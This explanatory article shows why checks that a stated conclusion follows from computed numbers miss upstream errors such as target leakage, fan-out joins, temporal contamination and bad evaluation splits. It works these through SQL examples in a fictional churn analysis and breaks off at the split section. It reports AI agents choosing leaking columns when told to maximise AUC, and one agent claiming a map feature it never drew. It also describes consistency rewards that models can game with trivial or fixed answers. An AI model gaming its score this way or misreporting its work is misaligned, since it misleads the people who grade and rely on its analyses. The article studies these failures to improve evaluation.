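# Data leakage and upstream modeling errors that pass conclusion-consistency checks

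## What a conclusion-consistency check and data leakage are

A data analysis is a chain of four parts. An analyst starts with data, transforms them (cleaning records, joining tables, fitting a model), obtains a result, usually one or more numbers, and states a conclusion. For example, a telephone company may want to predict which customers will cancel next month, a task called churn prediction. The data are billing and call records. The transformation gathers them into one row per customer and fits a model to the rows. The result is a score for how well the model predicts, and the conclusion might be that the model is good enough to decide who receives a discount. *SCIRIGOR* (Liu, Nie and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for scientific analysis by AI, describes the same chain, with a side branch for figures.

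AI agents (language models that write and run code) now carry out many such analyses, and developers have to grade the results to compare agents and train better ones. A conclusion-consistency check tests whether the stated conclusion follows from the computed numbers, but not whether those numbers are right. Data leakage occurs earlier, when analysts building or testing a model let in information that the model would not legitimately have when it makes its predictions. Leakage usually makes the model's score too high, but a conclusion that follows from that score can still pass the check.

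### One reference answer, or a check on the conclusion

The simplest way to grade an analysis is to compare its result with a single stored correct answer, called the reference answer. *Grading the Grader* (2026), a case study of how to score an AI data analyst, uses only tasks with a single number as the correct answer. It calls this setting "narrow but rigorous" because it scales to hundreds of tasks and needs no subjective rubric. This method is hard to fault for a question like "what was the average invoice in March?"

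Analysts can reach different conclusions on open-ended questions, even from the same data. In one experiment, 29 research teams received the same data and were asked whether soccer referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, attribute this kind of disagreement to an accumulation of reasonable choices, and they reproduced it with AI analysts. They ran 4,946 analyses across three datasets and four language models, fixing the data, the hypothesis and the quantity to estimate. An AI auditor screened every run for invalid methods and passed 3,303 (67%). Among the runs that passed, estimates of whether people who watch more television news show a tighter link between ideology and policy views still ranged from negative to positive. The analysts differed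 in how many control variables they included, which regression they fitted, how they calculated standard errors and how they pooled survey years.

The size of that spread should be discounted, because two of the five instruction sets told the analysts to look for support for the hypothesis, and one of those openly encouraged them to try specifications until something worked. Also, a language model judged which analyses were valid. The human experiment has neither weakness and is enough to make the point, since a grader who used the majority's answer as the answer key would have marked nine teams wrong for choices that a competent analyst could defend.

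Some benchmarks compare responses with a reference answer without requiring an exact match. In *HeurekaBench* (2026), a language model breaks the reference and the response into small facts, and a response earns full marks if it contains all the reference facts and contradicts none. Extra findings don't lower the score. The judge model in *DSAEval* (2026) accepts valid methods that differ from the reference, and scores the choice of method separately from numerical accuracy. Both designs address the risk, which Liu and colleagues also note, that exact matching can reject a defensible alternative.

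A conclusion-consistency check goes further and uses no reference. The grader needs only the analyst's numbers and conclusion. Two analysts who chose different control variables and found opposite effects can both pass, because each conclusion agrees with the numbers behind it. The check also works when nobody knows the answer, as is usual in research and business. However, it provides no independent check of the numbers themselves.

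### VeriGraph

*VeriGraph* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a data-analysis agent that gives a clear example of such a check. As the agent solves a task, it builds an evidence graph, which is a network of nodes connected by one-way arrows, with no loops, leading from the raw files to the final answer. Some nodes hold data (tables, variables, computed values) and others hold claims written as sentences. The agent extends the graph using three operations.

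- **Tracing computation** happens automatically. When the agent runs code, the software compares the variables before and after, and reads the code to find which older variables went into each new one.
- **Binding** attaches a sentence to a computed value. The agent writes a template with a blank, and the software fills the blank from the variable. It rejects a template that has no blank, so every such claim hangs on something the code produced.
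- **Inferring** derives a new claim from existing ones. The agent lists the premises, states the conclusion and gives its reasoning.

One of the paper's worked cases concerns three warehouses. Warehouse A holds 120 units and sells 30 a day, and a delivery takes 6 days. The code divides 120 by 30 to get 4 days of stock, 2 days short of the delivery time. Warehouse B has 6 days to spare and C has 3. The agent binds three claims: A runs out in 4 days, A has a gap of −2 days, and A has the highest shortage risk (2, against 0 for the others). From these it infers that the company should restock A first. A reader who doubts the advice can trace it back through the claims to the table.

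Jin and colleagues train the agent by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts, receives a score for each and shifts towards what scored well. One part of the score is almost purely a conclusion-consistency check. A second language model reads the premises, reasoning and conclusion of each inference and judges whether the premises support the conclusion. A supported step scores +1, an unsupported one scores −0.5 (according to the paper's main text) or −1 (according to its appendix), and the agent receives the average. The judge is instructed to assess only the step itself, not whether the final answer is correct.

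The full reward is broader than that. Leaving aside small adjustments for missing or overlong answers, it is

R = 0.40 × execution + 0.35 × final answer + 0.15 × inference.

Execution is the share of code steps that ran without failing. For the final answer, the judge compares the agent's claims with a reference answer wherever the task has one, so VeriGraph does use references. Open-ended research tasks have none. There the judge scores relevance, depth and logical soundness, with a short summary of what the agent observed beside it. The combination seems to pay off even in plain accuracy: when Jin and colleagues trained on the final answer alone, the overall task score fell from 73.68 to 65.35. (That variant lost the execution reward as well as the inference reward, so the drop does not isolate the value of checking inferences.)

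Jin and colleagues acknowledge that binding "enforces provenance, not semantic truth", so a misleading description of a real variable stays in the graph until a judge or auditor notices it. Their showcase report on 138,236 card payments appears to contain an example. One bound claim gives fee rates between 10% and 99%, with a mean of 54.3%. Real card fees are far lower, and the most likely explanation is a misread unit. The claim's provenance is still correct because the figures came directly from the fee table.

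VeriGraph's grounding rate, the paper's main measure of verifiability, is 87.61%. To compute this rate, a language model splits each final answer into minimal factual claims. A retrieval step then selects the most relevant evidence that the agent itself exposed, and a judge decides whether it is enough to support each claim. The grounding rate is the percentage of claims that are supported. It measures whether an answer agrees with the agent's own evidence, without checking either against an outside source of truth. GPT-5.4, running as an ordinary coding agent, came next at 78.52%, but the comparison is not exactly equivalent because VeriGraph composes its answers from claims in its graph and those claims then serve as the evidence, whereas the judge searches the other agents' whole transcripts. Jin and colleagues report grounding rates alongside task scores because grounding and correctness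 can differ widely. A variant of VeriGraph that skipped one stage of training had a grounding rate of 95.01% but an overall task score of 37.78.

### Training data, test data and AUC

The upstream errors that matter most here concern predictive models. An analyst who builds such a model divides the data into training data and test data, following a rule called the evaluation split. The analyst fits the model to the training data, then uses the test data, which are kept out of the fitting, to measure how well the model predicts new cases. If any information from the test data reaches the training process, the measured performance is too optimistic. For this reason, *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for science that uses machine learning, requires researchers to keep the two sets separate.

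A common score for models that predict a yes-or-no outcome is AUC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". For a model that predicts which customers will leave, AUC is the probability that it gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen customer who left than to a randomly chosen one who stayed, counting a tie as half. For example, suppose the model gives two leavers risks of 0.9 and 0.4, and three stayers risks of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. It orders five of the six leaver-stayer pairs correctly and gets one wrong (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

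### Leakage

The standard definition of leakage comes from *Leakage in data mining*, by Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues (2012). They define it as the introduction of information about the target, the thing to predict, "that should not be legitimately available to mine from". Whether an analyst may legitimately use a column depends on what the model is for and when it will run, so Kaufman and colleagues start from an explicit statement of the modelling goal. Their remedy is to strictly separate learning from predicting. They wrote partly in response to public data-mining competitions in which leakage had caused controversy, and they found earlier accounts too narrow, in particular for data whose rows are not independent of one another.

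Leakage is one kind of upstream error, but others, such as a wrong join, can spoil an analysis without leaking anything. In all the errors below, the code runs. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) calls such faults silent errors, meaning logical flaws that give wrong results without raising an error message. In one of its cases, an agent reported that it had drawn a 5.5 km risk zone on a map and saved the image. The file existed, but the zone was not on the map.

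**Target leakage** occurs when a model's input is a copy, a proxy or a consequence of the outcome. One published model, used as an exercise on UCSB Library's teaching page *Data leakage*, predicted from 80 inputs who would develop high blood pressure within the following year. *REFORMS* reports that later researchers found drugs for high blood pressure among the inputs. A sepsis prediction tool from Epic, which makes hospital record systems, had a similar flaw because it used antibiotics as an input. Target leakage is easier to miss when there are many inputs, since someone has to check every one. No formula can determine whether an input leaks the outcome. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), leave that judgement to knowledge of the field and want researchers to use it to justify each input.

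**Bad joins** combine tables at different levels of detail. *Grain Theory* (Karayannidis, 2026) gives an example in which one table has revenue per customer, sales channel and date, and another has units sold per customer, product and date. An engineer joins them on customer and date, then sums revenue and units. If a customer used two channels and bought three products on one day, the join pairs every channel with every product and yields six rows, so the totals count that day's revenue three times and its units twice. This is a fan-out join (Karayannidis uses the older name, fan trap). In a small test sample with one channel and one product per customer and day, the join repeats no rows, so the totals look right. A join can also lose rows, such as those for customers who never called support and so have no match in the support table.

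**Temporal contamination** means that data from after the prediction date reach the inputs or the training rows. *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?* (2026), on predicting student outcomes from the logs of online courses, states the condition exactly. Let τ(r) be the time of record r, and let t be the cutoff. The permitted records for student i are

R_i^(≤t) = { r ∈ R_i : τ(r) ≤ t },

and the inputs must be a function of these records alone. The order of operations matters too. The analyst has to cut off the later records before joining or averaging anything. An average of weekly logins over the whole course already contains the later weeks, and no filter applied afterwards can take them out again.

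**A wrong evaluation split** makes the test easier than the real task. The split may put the same customer on both sides, or it may come after a step that has already mixed the two sides. Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of oversampling, in which an analyst copies or synthesises extra cases of a rare outcome. Oversampling before the split leaves data derived from the training cases in the test set. A random split can also be wrong when the model will be used to predict the future. A churn model that will score next month's customers needs an out-of-time test, on a later period than any used to build it. If the analyst shuffles all the months together, the model is trained on some data from March and tested on some from February.

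These categories overlap. *When Administrative Networks Fail* (2025), a study of student dropout, lists three ways for leakage to arise: outcome-related inputs, future information, and preprocessing that spans the split. Bad joins are not on the list, and a join that only triples revenue is not leakage. But a fan-out join that runs before a random split causes leakage by scattering copies of one customer across training and test data. According to *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026), duplicates that cross a split can make the test partly a measure of memorisation. A join can also cause temporal contamination by attaching rows dated after the cutoff. In the case of the shuffled months, a bad split caused the temporal contamination.

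Target leakage and temporal contamination often occur together because consequences come after their causes. A "reason for leaving" field, for example, reveals the outcome using information from after the prediction date. But target leakage can also occur without temporal contamination. A patient may already be taking the blood-pressure drugs on the prediction date, so every timestamp is in order, yet Kapoor and Narayanan observe that the drugs make the prediction trivial.

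## Why a check on the conclusion cannot see an error in the computation

Let R be the results an analyst reports and C the conclusion. A pure conclusion-consistency check is a function V(R, C) that returns pass or fail. Its inputs do not include the raw data, the joins, the input columns or the evaluation split, which limits the errors it can detect.

Suppose an analyst at one telephone company builds a churn model from records that all predate the prediction date, tests it on a later month and gets an AUC of 0.83. An analyst at a rival company has weaker data but also gets 0.83, because one of her columns counts support calls up to a week after the prediction date, when departing customers are already phoning to cancel. Both companies require an AUC of at least 0.80, so both analysts conclude that their model is good enough to use. Because V is a function and receives the same R and C from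 both analysts, it either passes both analyses or fails both.

A smarter judge doesn't help, because the argument doesn't depend on how good V is. If the judge is a language model whose verdicts vary from run to run, V gives a probability of passing instead of a fixed verdict, but that probability is the same for both analyses.

On the same data, the two methods would usually give different scores, perhaps 0.76 without the late calls and 0.83 with them. One analyst would then write that the model scores below 0.80, and the other that it scores above 0.80. Each conclusion follows from its number, so the check passes both again. This outcome depends on how well analysts match their conclusions to their numbers, which researchers can measure, whereas the case of identical inputs is settled by logic alone.

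VeriGraph's inference judge is close to a pure V, though it also reads the user's question and the agent's reasoning. This extra text would help detect a leak only if it differed between a clean analysis and a leaked one, and an analyst who hasn't noticed a leak will usually give the same reasoning in both cases.

### Valid arguments and sound ones

Logicians have an old distinction for this. In the definitions of the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness*, a deductive argument is valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are also true. A conclusion-consistency check tests for something like validity. (Only "something like", because conclusions from data rarely follow with certainty. Jin and colleagues accept an inference that the premises at least "clearly" license.)

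Written out in full, the churn argument is:

1. The model's AUC on next month's customers will be about 0.83.
2. A model with an AUC above 0.80 is worth using.
3. Therefore this model is worth using.

Leakage makes the first line false but leaves the form of the argument intact. The analyst correctly computed an AUC of 0.83 on her test rows. She then assumed, probably without saying so, that those rows resemble what the model will face next month, and that assumption is false. A strict judge could fairly object that the conclusion doesn't follow without the assumption. But the clean analysis needs the same assumption, so the judge would have to fail it too. If both analysts stated it, both would pass.

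An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion. Without the late calls, the second company's model might have scored 0.81, and using it would have been the right decision. Advice can therefore pass the check, and even be correct, when the computation behind it is wrong.

### What a pass is worth

Practical checks make mistakes, so it is useful to ask how much a pass should raise confidence in an analysis. Bayes' rule gives the answer:

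odds(correct | pass) = odds(correct) × P(pass | correct) / P(pass | incorrect).

Here "correct" means free of upstream errors. The first term on the right is the odds before the check. The fraction, called the likelihood ratio, compares how often correct and incorrect analyses pass.

Suppose 60 of 100 analyses are correct. If a check passes 90% of the correct analyses and 30% of the incorrect ones, the ratio of the pass rates is 3. The check passes 54 correct and 12 incorrect analyses, so a pass raises the chance that an analysis is correct from 60% to 82%. If the check passes 90% of both groups, the ratio is 1 and the chance stays at 60%, however demanding the check may look. Liu and colleagues measured pass rates for AI agents of 91.8% when the results were right and 91.0% when they were wrong. That is a ratio of 1.01, which would raise the chance from 60% to 60.2%.

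Leakage leaves the ratio near 1 because it changes the number before the analyst reads it and writes a sentence about it. Whether that sentence fits the number depends on how carefully she writes.

Two things could still change the ratio. If careless analysts tend both to leak data and to overstate their findings, a pass would be mildly reassuring. But if results from leaked data are easier to write about, because they are higher and need less hedging, a pass would count slightly against the analysis.

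Consistency is more informative when the error is in the step being checked. *CLARity* (2025), which trains language models on multiple-choice questions, found that responses with wrong answers were much less consistent than responses with right ones. In one common failure, the model reasoned its way to one option but gave another as its final answer. Comparing the reasoning with the answer exposes this. A bad join happens before the AUC is calculated, so checking the conclusion against the AUC doesn't expose it.

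### Implausible scores, reruns, agreement and column names

An experienced reader who sees an AUC of 0.99 for churn will suspect a leak, and R alone is enough to raise the suspicion. That is a real limit on the argument, which applies only where a valid analysis could have produced the same R. (The reader is also no longer asking whether C follows from R, but whether R is believable.)

Many leaks raise scores too little to be noticed this way. *LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied models that predict which hospital patients will die, with inputs such as length of stay that nobody knows at the time of prediction. On 430,731 real admissions, the leaking inputs raised AUC by only 0.07. They raised the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends more heavily on false alarms when deaths are rare, by 0.38. But a reader can see such a rise only by comparison with a clean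 model, and anyone who can build that model already knows which inputs to remove. Reusing the test set to choose among models inflates AUC even less, by about 0.04 according to *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (Roth, 2026).

Rerunning the code catches numbers that the analyst mistyped or invented. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish computational reproducibility, where the same code and data give the same results, from their broader standard, which also requires a correct analysis of the data. A rerun tests only computational reproducibility. The same join duplicates the same rows, and the late support calls are still in the table. Changing the random seed helps little, because a leak shifts the score in one direction on every run.

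Perhaps several independent analyses would do better? That depends on how independent their errors are. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), on majority voting in competition mathematics, gives the effective number of votes among N attempts as

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two attempts. With ρ = 0.3, eight attempts are worth 2.6 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 1/0.3, or about 3.3. If every attempt reads the same contaminated column, ρ approaches 1 and all the attempts together are worth about one.

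Tests on exam questions show how far this can go:

- Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed repeated answers to graduate-level science questions. When at least 80% of the samples from one model, gpt-4.1, agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time. Agreement did predict correctness in every comparison, but weakly.
- Using different models helps less than one might hope. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.
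- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models, so better models may not bring more independence.

None of these is a test of data analysis, where analysts' errors can share a more direct cause. A fault in one of the datasets that Bertran and colleagues gave their AI analysts would have affected every run on that dataset. Agreement between runs is a more useful check when the error is in one analyst's own code. If one run in ten oversamples before the split, its score will probably stand out.

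Finally, a judge may read the column names. A column called `cancellation_call_count` is suspicious in a churn model, and a judge who objects to it has found a real problem. The invariance argument doesn't apply to this judge, because V(R, C, names) takes the column names as an extra input.

Column names are also an unreliable sign of leakage. A filter based on a list of forbidden names caught the leak in all ten runs, but in none after Bao and colleagues renamed the leaking hospital columns, for example from length of stay to `severity_index`. Their other method looks up when each column becomes available, and treats a derived column as unavailable if any of its sources is. It caught the leak in all ten runs under every naming scheme. However, it relies on the analyst to declare each column's sources, so it would not detect a false declaration.

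### What each level of access reveals

These attempts to fix the check work only to the extent that they give the checker something beyond R and C. The table lists six levels of access, each including everything above it. The entries are deductions about what a careful checker could find, not measured detection rates.

| Access | Target leakage | Bad join | Temporal contamination | Wrong evaluation split |
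|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the conclusion | No | No | No | No |
| Text and numbers | Only if the score is implausible | Only if a total or row count is impossible | Only if the score is implausible | Only if the score is implausible |
| Rerun | Nothing new | Nothing new | Nothing new | Nothing new |
| Code | Only if a name gives it away | Usually, by counting rows before and after the join | A missing date filter, but not a field that someone later overwrote | Usually |
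| Meaning and timing of each field | Yes, if someone judges every input | Yes, including which keys should be unique | Yes, if the recorded times are right | Yes, including whether rows belong to the same customer |
| Fresh outcomes | As a fall in the score | Only if it inflated the score | As a fall in the score | As a fall in the score |

The first two rows describe what most readers of a published analysis have access to. Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined studies that used machine learning to predict civil wars and concluded that nobody could have caught the errors by reading the papers.

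Code exposes procedural mistakes. Roth's software, for instance, raises an error if an analyst fits a model to data that hasn't gone through a registered split, or runs a final test twice on the same test data. Roth acknowledges that the software cannot detect a column that encodes the outcome under another name.

The fifth level is needed because identical code can be right for one field and wrong for another. Some hospital records in *LeakBench* include a flag for each diagnosis that shows whether the patient had the condition on arrival. A model that predicts at admission whether a patient will die can legitimately use pneumonia the patient arrived with, but pneumonia that developed during the stay is a leak, even though both may have the same diagnosis code and sit in the same column.

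Comparing predictions with fresh outcomes is the only test in the table that doesn't require someone to suspect a particular fault. The company scores its current customers, waits a month and compares the predictions with what happened. If the AUC falls from 0.83 to 0.74, either the model was faulty or conditions have changed, but the drop alone doesn't distinguish a leak from a new competitor's price cut. The test also wouldn't reveal a join that tripled the revenue total without changing the ranking of customers. To find that error, someone has to compare the total with the company's accounts.

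### Training on the check

Developers can use a consistency check to train an agent as well as to grade it. If the reward depends only on V(R, C), two agents that report the same results and conclusions get the same reward, however they computed the results. Training therefore gives the agent no incentive to repair a join, drop a leaking column or choose a better split.

*Consistency as Inductive Bias* (2026) proves a similar point for models that answer questions about images. If the reward is 1 whenever a model gives the same answer to two equivalent versions of a question, a model that ignores the image and the question and always gives one fixed answer earns the full reward, even if that answer is wrong. *Learning via Self-Consistency for Diffusion-based Video Reasoning* (2026) warns that models that mark objects in video can also learn to agree by marking nothing. Both papers concern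 agreement between answers, not between numbers and a conclusion. The parallel in data analysis would be an agent that computes something trivial and draws a trivial conclusion from it.

*Consistency as Inductive Bias* addresses this by giving the bonus only when both answers are correct. That requires a known correct answer, which open-ended analysis usually lacks. Consistency rewards can help without one when wrong answers tend to be inconsistent, as they were in *CLARity*, but wrong answers caused by upstream errors don't tend to be inconsistent.

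In VeriGraph's training, when a task has a reference answer, the final-answer part of the reward discourages errors in the computation, because a wrong join will often give a wrong answer. But about 3,700 of the 12,000 training prompts came from a source of open-ended tasks, which have no reference answer. For these tasks, the final-answer judge sees the agent's work only through a summary of at most six messages of 280 characters each. A fan-out join runs without error, so it does not reduce the agent's execution reward, and a summary that short could easily omit it.

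A consistency reward might even favour leaked analyses. VeriGraph instructs its judge to approve an inference only when the premises clearly justify it. An AUC of 0.83 clearly justifies "the model clears 0.80", whereas an AUC of 0.79 with a wide margin of error needs a more careful sentence, which is easier to get wrong. If agents failed more often on such sentences, training would gradually favour whatever produced firmer numbers. This is an inference that no study cited above has measured. The effect may also be small, because an agent with a weak result can pass by saying that the model isn't good enough. The nearly equal pass rates that Liu and colleagues found give no sign of a strong advantage for wrong results either, although they cover errors of every kind and come from evaluation, not training.

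The evidence is much stronger when the objective is the score itself. Bao and colleagues asked AI agents to maximise AUC without saying when the prediction would be made. Two current models, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and GPT-6-astra, each chose leaking columns in all ten runs. So did a simple procedure with no language model, which repeatedly added whichever column raised the score most. Claude Fable 5.1, however, avoided the leaking columns in a smaller test. For DeepSeek and GPT-6-astra, an explicit instruction to predict at admission and use no later information reduced the number of runs with leaking columns from ten to zero. That instruction supplied the one fact about timing that the agents needed, which is in neither the AUC nor the conclusion.

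## A churn analysis worked through with four hidden errors

The example in this section is fictional. Its numbers are round to make the arithmetic easy to check, and they don't show how large such errors are in practice.

A telephone company has 10,000 customers on 1 June, all of whom joined at least a year earlier. Of these, 1,000 leave during June, so the churn rate is 10%. On the evening of 30 June, an analyst searches the company's records for a way to predict which customers will leave. The company wants to send likely leavers an offer on the first day of each month, starting in July, so the prediction date for the June data is 1 June.

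*The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (Roy, 2026), an audit of a public dataset of telephone customers, prices a retention offer at $50 and a missed leaver at 24 months of revenue. Suppose the average bill here is $50 a month, so the offer equals one free month and each leaver costs the company $1,200. Suppose also that one leaver in five accepts the offer and stays, whereas Roy's costs in effect assume that every offer works. An offer to someone who was about to leave then saves $240 on average, a fifth of $1,200. Since an offer costs $50 whoever receives it, the company should write to a group of customers only if more than 50/240 of them, or 20.8%, would otherwise leave.

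Recall is the share of all leavers that a rule selects. Precision is the share of selected customers who leave, so a campaign needs a precision of at least 20.8% to break even.

The analyst could also be an AI agent. Akimov, Nwadike and colleagues (2025) gave an agent data on 10,000 bank customers. In about 30 minutes, it tested hypotheses about which customers leave, built over 200 new input columns, fitted models and produced business advice in plain language.

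Each error below occurs in a separate version of the analysis.

### Target leakage: a flag that records the cancellation

When a customer asks to cancel, the company's retention team phones back and sets a flag called `retention_call` to 1. The system resets every flag to 0 at the start of each month. The analyst tries the simplest rule, predicting that flagged customers leave.

```sql
-- run on 30 June
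SELECT retention_call,
       COUNT(*)          AS customers,
       SUM(left_in_june) AS leavers
FROM customers
GROUP BY retention_call;
```

| retention_call | customers | leavers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 990 | 900 |
| 0 | 9,010 | 100 |

The rule flags 990 customers, including 900 of the 1,000 leavers, so recall is 90% and precision is 90.9%. The other 90 flagged customers changed their minds after the call. For a yes-or-no rule, AUC is (1 + recall − the share of stayers flagged)/2, which here is (1 + 0.90 − 0.01)/2, or 0.945. The analyst concludes that the flag finds nine in ten leavers with few false alarms, and that the company should send its offers to flagged customers.

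That conclusion follows from the numbers, since 90.9% is far above 20.8%. It would even count as verifiable in the sense Jin and colleagues use for VeriGraph, because the 90% traces back to a real column in the customer table.

On 1 June, however, the flag is 0 for everyone, so the rule selects nobody, recall is zero, and AUC is 0.5. The flag appears to predict cancellations because the retention team sets it after customers ask to cancel.

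insideAI News' *Ask a Data Scientist* (2014) gives a close parallel from a software company, where the input was the name of each customer's service representative. One representative took over the accounts of customers who had already said they would leave, so that name predicted churn very well in the old data and was useless for new customers. *Feature Leakage*, a teaching page, uses a column for calls to a cancellation hotline, which gives 99% accuracy in testing and doesn't exist yet when the forecast is due.

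Leaks like this can be much harder to recognise when nobody remembers what a column means. Elder (2014), in *It is a Mistake to Accept Leaks from the Future*, describes a project to find members of an auto club who might buy insurance. His team noticed a code that always indicated an insurance buyer. After a long enquiry, they learned that it recorded the type of insurance cancellation, and only someone who has bought insurance can cancel it. Elder partly blames data warehouses, which hold the latest facts about each customer and can't easily reproduce what the company knew on an earlier date. He recommends date-stamping records and regularly archiving the whole collection.

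Testing on a later month wouldn't expose this error if the analyst built that month's table the same way. A table extracted on 31 July would again contain the flags the retention team had set during the month, and recall would again be about 90%. *bioLeak* (2026), which presents a software package for finding leakage, notes more generally that target leakage can persist even when the train-test split looks well designed.

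A cancellation flag can still be a legitimate input if it covers only cancellations made before the prediction date. *Predicting Customer Churn* (Gregory, 2018) describes the model that won a contest to predict churn at KKBOX, a music streaming service, and one of its inputs was whether the customer had cancelled in the prior month. KKBOX customers commonly cancel one plan and later take out another, so many customers who have cancelled before can still churn.

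### Fan-out join: one leaver becomes three

In the second version, the analyst wants to know whether slow customer support drives people away. She joins the customer table to the table of support tickets. Every customer had one ticket on 1 June. Leaving creates two more, one for the final bill and one for the returned equipment, so by 30 June each customer who left has three tickets and each customer who stayed still has one.

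```sql
CREATE TABLE model_rows AS
SELECT c.customer_id, c.postcode, c.signup_month,
       c.left_in_june, t.hours_to_resolve
FROM customers c
JOIN tickets t ON t.customer_id = c.customer_id;

SELECT AVG(1.0 * left_in_june) FROM model_rows;   -- 0.25
```

The joined table has 1,000 × 3 + 9,000 × 1 = 12,000 rows, of which 3,000 belong to leavers, so the query gives a churn rate of 25%. Since 25% is above 20.8%, the analyst concludes that churn is high enough to justify offering everyone a free month. This conclusion follows from the 25% figure, so a conclusion-consistency check should pass it.

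The true rate is 10%, which is well below break-even. The analyst can get it by counting the tickets for each customer first and joining afterwards, so that each customer keeps one row:

```sql
SELECT c.customer_id, c.left_in_june, t.n_tickets
FROM customers c
LEFT JOIN (SELECT customer_id, COUNT(*) AS n_tickets
           FROM tickets
           GROUP BY customer_id) t
  ON t.customer_id = c.customer_id;
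```

Comparing the number of rows before the join (10,000) and after it (12,000) would also have revealed the fault. A manager who knows that about 1,000 customers leave each month would have noticed it too. Karayannidis notes in *Grain Theory* that recognising an inflated total requires knowing what the figure should be, which the joined table doesn't show. In *Pipeline Denotational Design* (2026), he adds that AI agents write code that runs fluently but are no better than engineers at noticing that its result is wrong. He states this as a judgement, and his measurements were still in progress.

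Some software corrects for repeated rows automatically. Google Cloud's *Understanding symmetric aggregates* explains how Looker, a reporting tool, avoids adding the same order total twice after a join. This works only if someone has specified which column uniquely identifies each row and how the tables relate.

A join can also lose data silently. *Beyond Reproducible Research* (2026) joins two small tables by country and year, one of which has "US" where the other has "USA". Depending on the type of join, the result has six rows, three rows with a column of missing values, or no rows, and none of the joins produces a warning.

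The corrected query also introduces a new leak. Its `n_tickets` column is 3 for every leaver and 1 for every stayer, so it predicts churn perfectly, but only because leaving creates tickets. The analyst must also exclude tickets opened on or after 1 June, after which everyone has one ticket and the column predicts nothing. Leaks often come in groups like this. According to insideAI News, removing an obvious one can make the effect of the others worse. Elder reports that Dorian Pyle, who wrote a book on data preparation, worked on problems where he had to remove the best remaining input seven times because each was a leak from the future.

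The repeated rows cause another problem if the analyst then fits a model. Suppose she randomly puts 80% of the 12,000 rows in the training data and 20% in the test data. Each leaver's row has two sibling rows from the same customer, while a stayer's row has none. If a leaver's row is in the test data, the chance that both siblings are there too is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, so the chance that at least one is in the training data is 96%.

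The test data will contain about 600 rows from leavers and about 1,800 from stayers. About 576 of the leaver rows have a sibling in training, and none of the stayer rows do. A rule that labels a test row "leaver" whenever the same customer appears in the training data would therefore have 96% recall and 100% precision, without using any information about why people leave. A model can approximate this rule without the customer number, because a rare combination of postcode and sign-up month can identify a customer almost as well. How closely a model does so depends on its inputs and flexibility. If the data had only one row per customer, the rule would not label any test row "leaver".

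### Temporal contamination: silence measured after the customer has gone

Customers who lose interest in a service may stop logging in before they cancel. In the third version, the analyst selects customers who haven't logged in for more than 14 days.

```sql
SELECT customer_id,
       DATE '2026-06-30' - MAX(login_date) AS days_since_login
FROM logins
GROUP BY customer_id;
```

The rule selects 950 leavers and 1,350 stayers. Recall is 95%, precision is 950/2,300, or 41.3%, and AUC is 0.90. The analyst concludes that two weeks of silence is a strong warning sign, and that writing to silent customers will be profitable because 41.3% is about twice the break-even precision.

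A judge who reads only the numbers and the conclusion has no reason to object. The idea is sensible, the precision isn't suspiciously high, and the name `days_since_login` describes the column accurately.

The fault is the date from which the query counts. A customer who left on 10 June and hasn't logged in since has been silent for at least 20 days by 30 June, but the silence is a result of leaving. To measure what the company could have known on 1 June, the analyst has to change two things:

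```sql
SELECT customer_id,
       DATE '2026-06-01' - MAX(login_date) AS days_since_login
FROM logins
WHERE login_date < DATE '2026-06-01'
GROUP BY customer_id;
```

| | Measured on 30 June | Measured on 1 June |
|---|---|---|
| Leavers selected | 950 | 300 |
| Stayers selected | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| Recall | 95% | 30% |
| Precision | 41.3% | 18.2% |
| AUC | 0.90 | 0.575 |

Silence still helps predict churn on 1 June, since 18.2% of silent customers leave, compared with 10% of all customers. But 18.2% is below the break-even rate, so the correct conclusion is that the campaign would lose money.

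Changing the date in the subtraction without adding the `WHERE` line would fix only part of the error, because `MAX(login_date)` would still include logins from June. A retained customer who was inactive on 1 June but logged in again on the 12th would drop out of the selected group, making precision look better than it is.

Elder describes the same mistake in finance. An investment system predicted the direction of a market index correctly 70% of the time. He eventually reproduced it with a simple three-day average of prices centred on the current day, which meant the average included the next day's price. *A Leakage-Aware Data Layer For Student Analytics* (2025) lists an example from education, in which a model of student dropout uses the total number of terms enrolled. If an analyst counts the terms from the full record, the total reveals who stayed.

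The usual remedy is to limit inputs strictly by date. *A Semi-Supervised and Inductive Embedding Model for Churn Prediction* (2018), on mobile games, takes inputs and outcomes from periods that don't overlap. In *How Early Is Early Enough?* (2026), Han, Xiao and colleagues used KKBOX data to study how many days of a new customer's behaviour are needed to predict churn. For a window of N days, they used only records from before day N. They also rebuilt the churn labels from the payment records to avoid a known leak of about 1% through subscription expiry dates.

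A clearly stated rule is still easy to misapply. Gregory's method counts the days since a customer's last login back from the start of the period being modelled. But in his worked example, a login on 30 January is 1 day old for the January data and 29 days old for the February data, which means counting back from the last day of each period, 31 January and 28 February. Whether this gave the model an unfair advantage depends on what the contest allowed entrants to know at each date. For the telephone company, counting from the end of the month would be the same error as the one above.

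### Wrong evaluation split: the same customers on both sides

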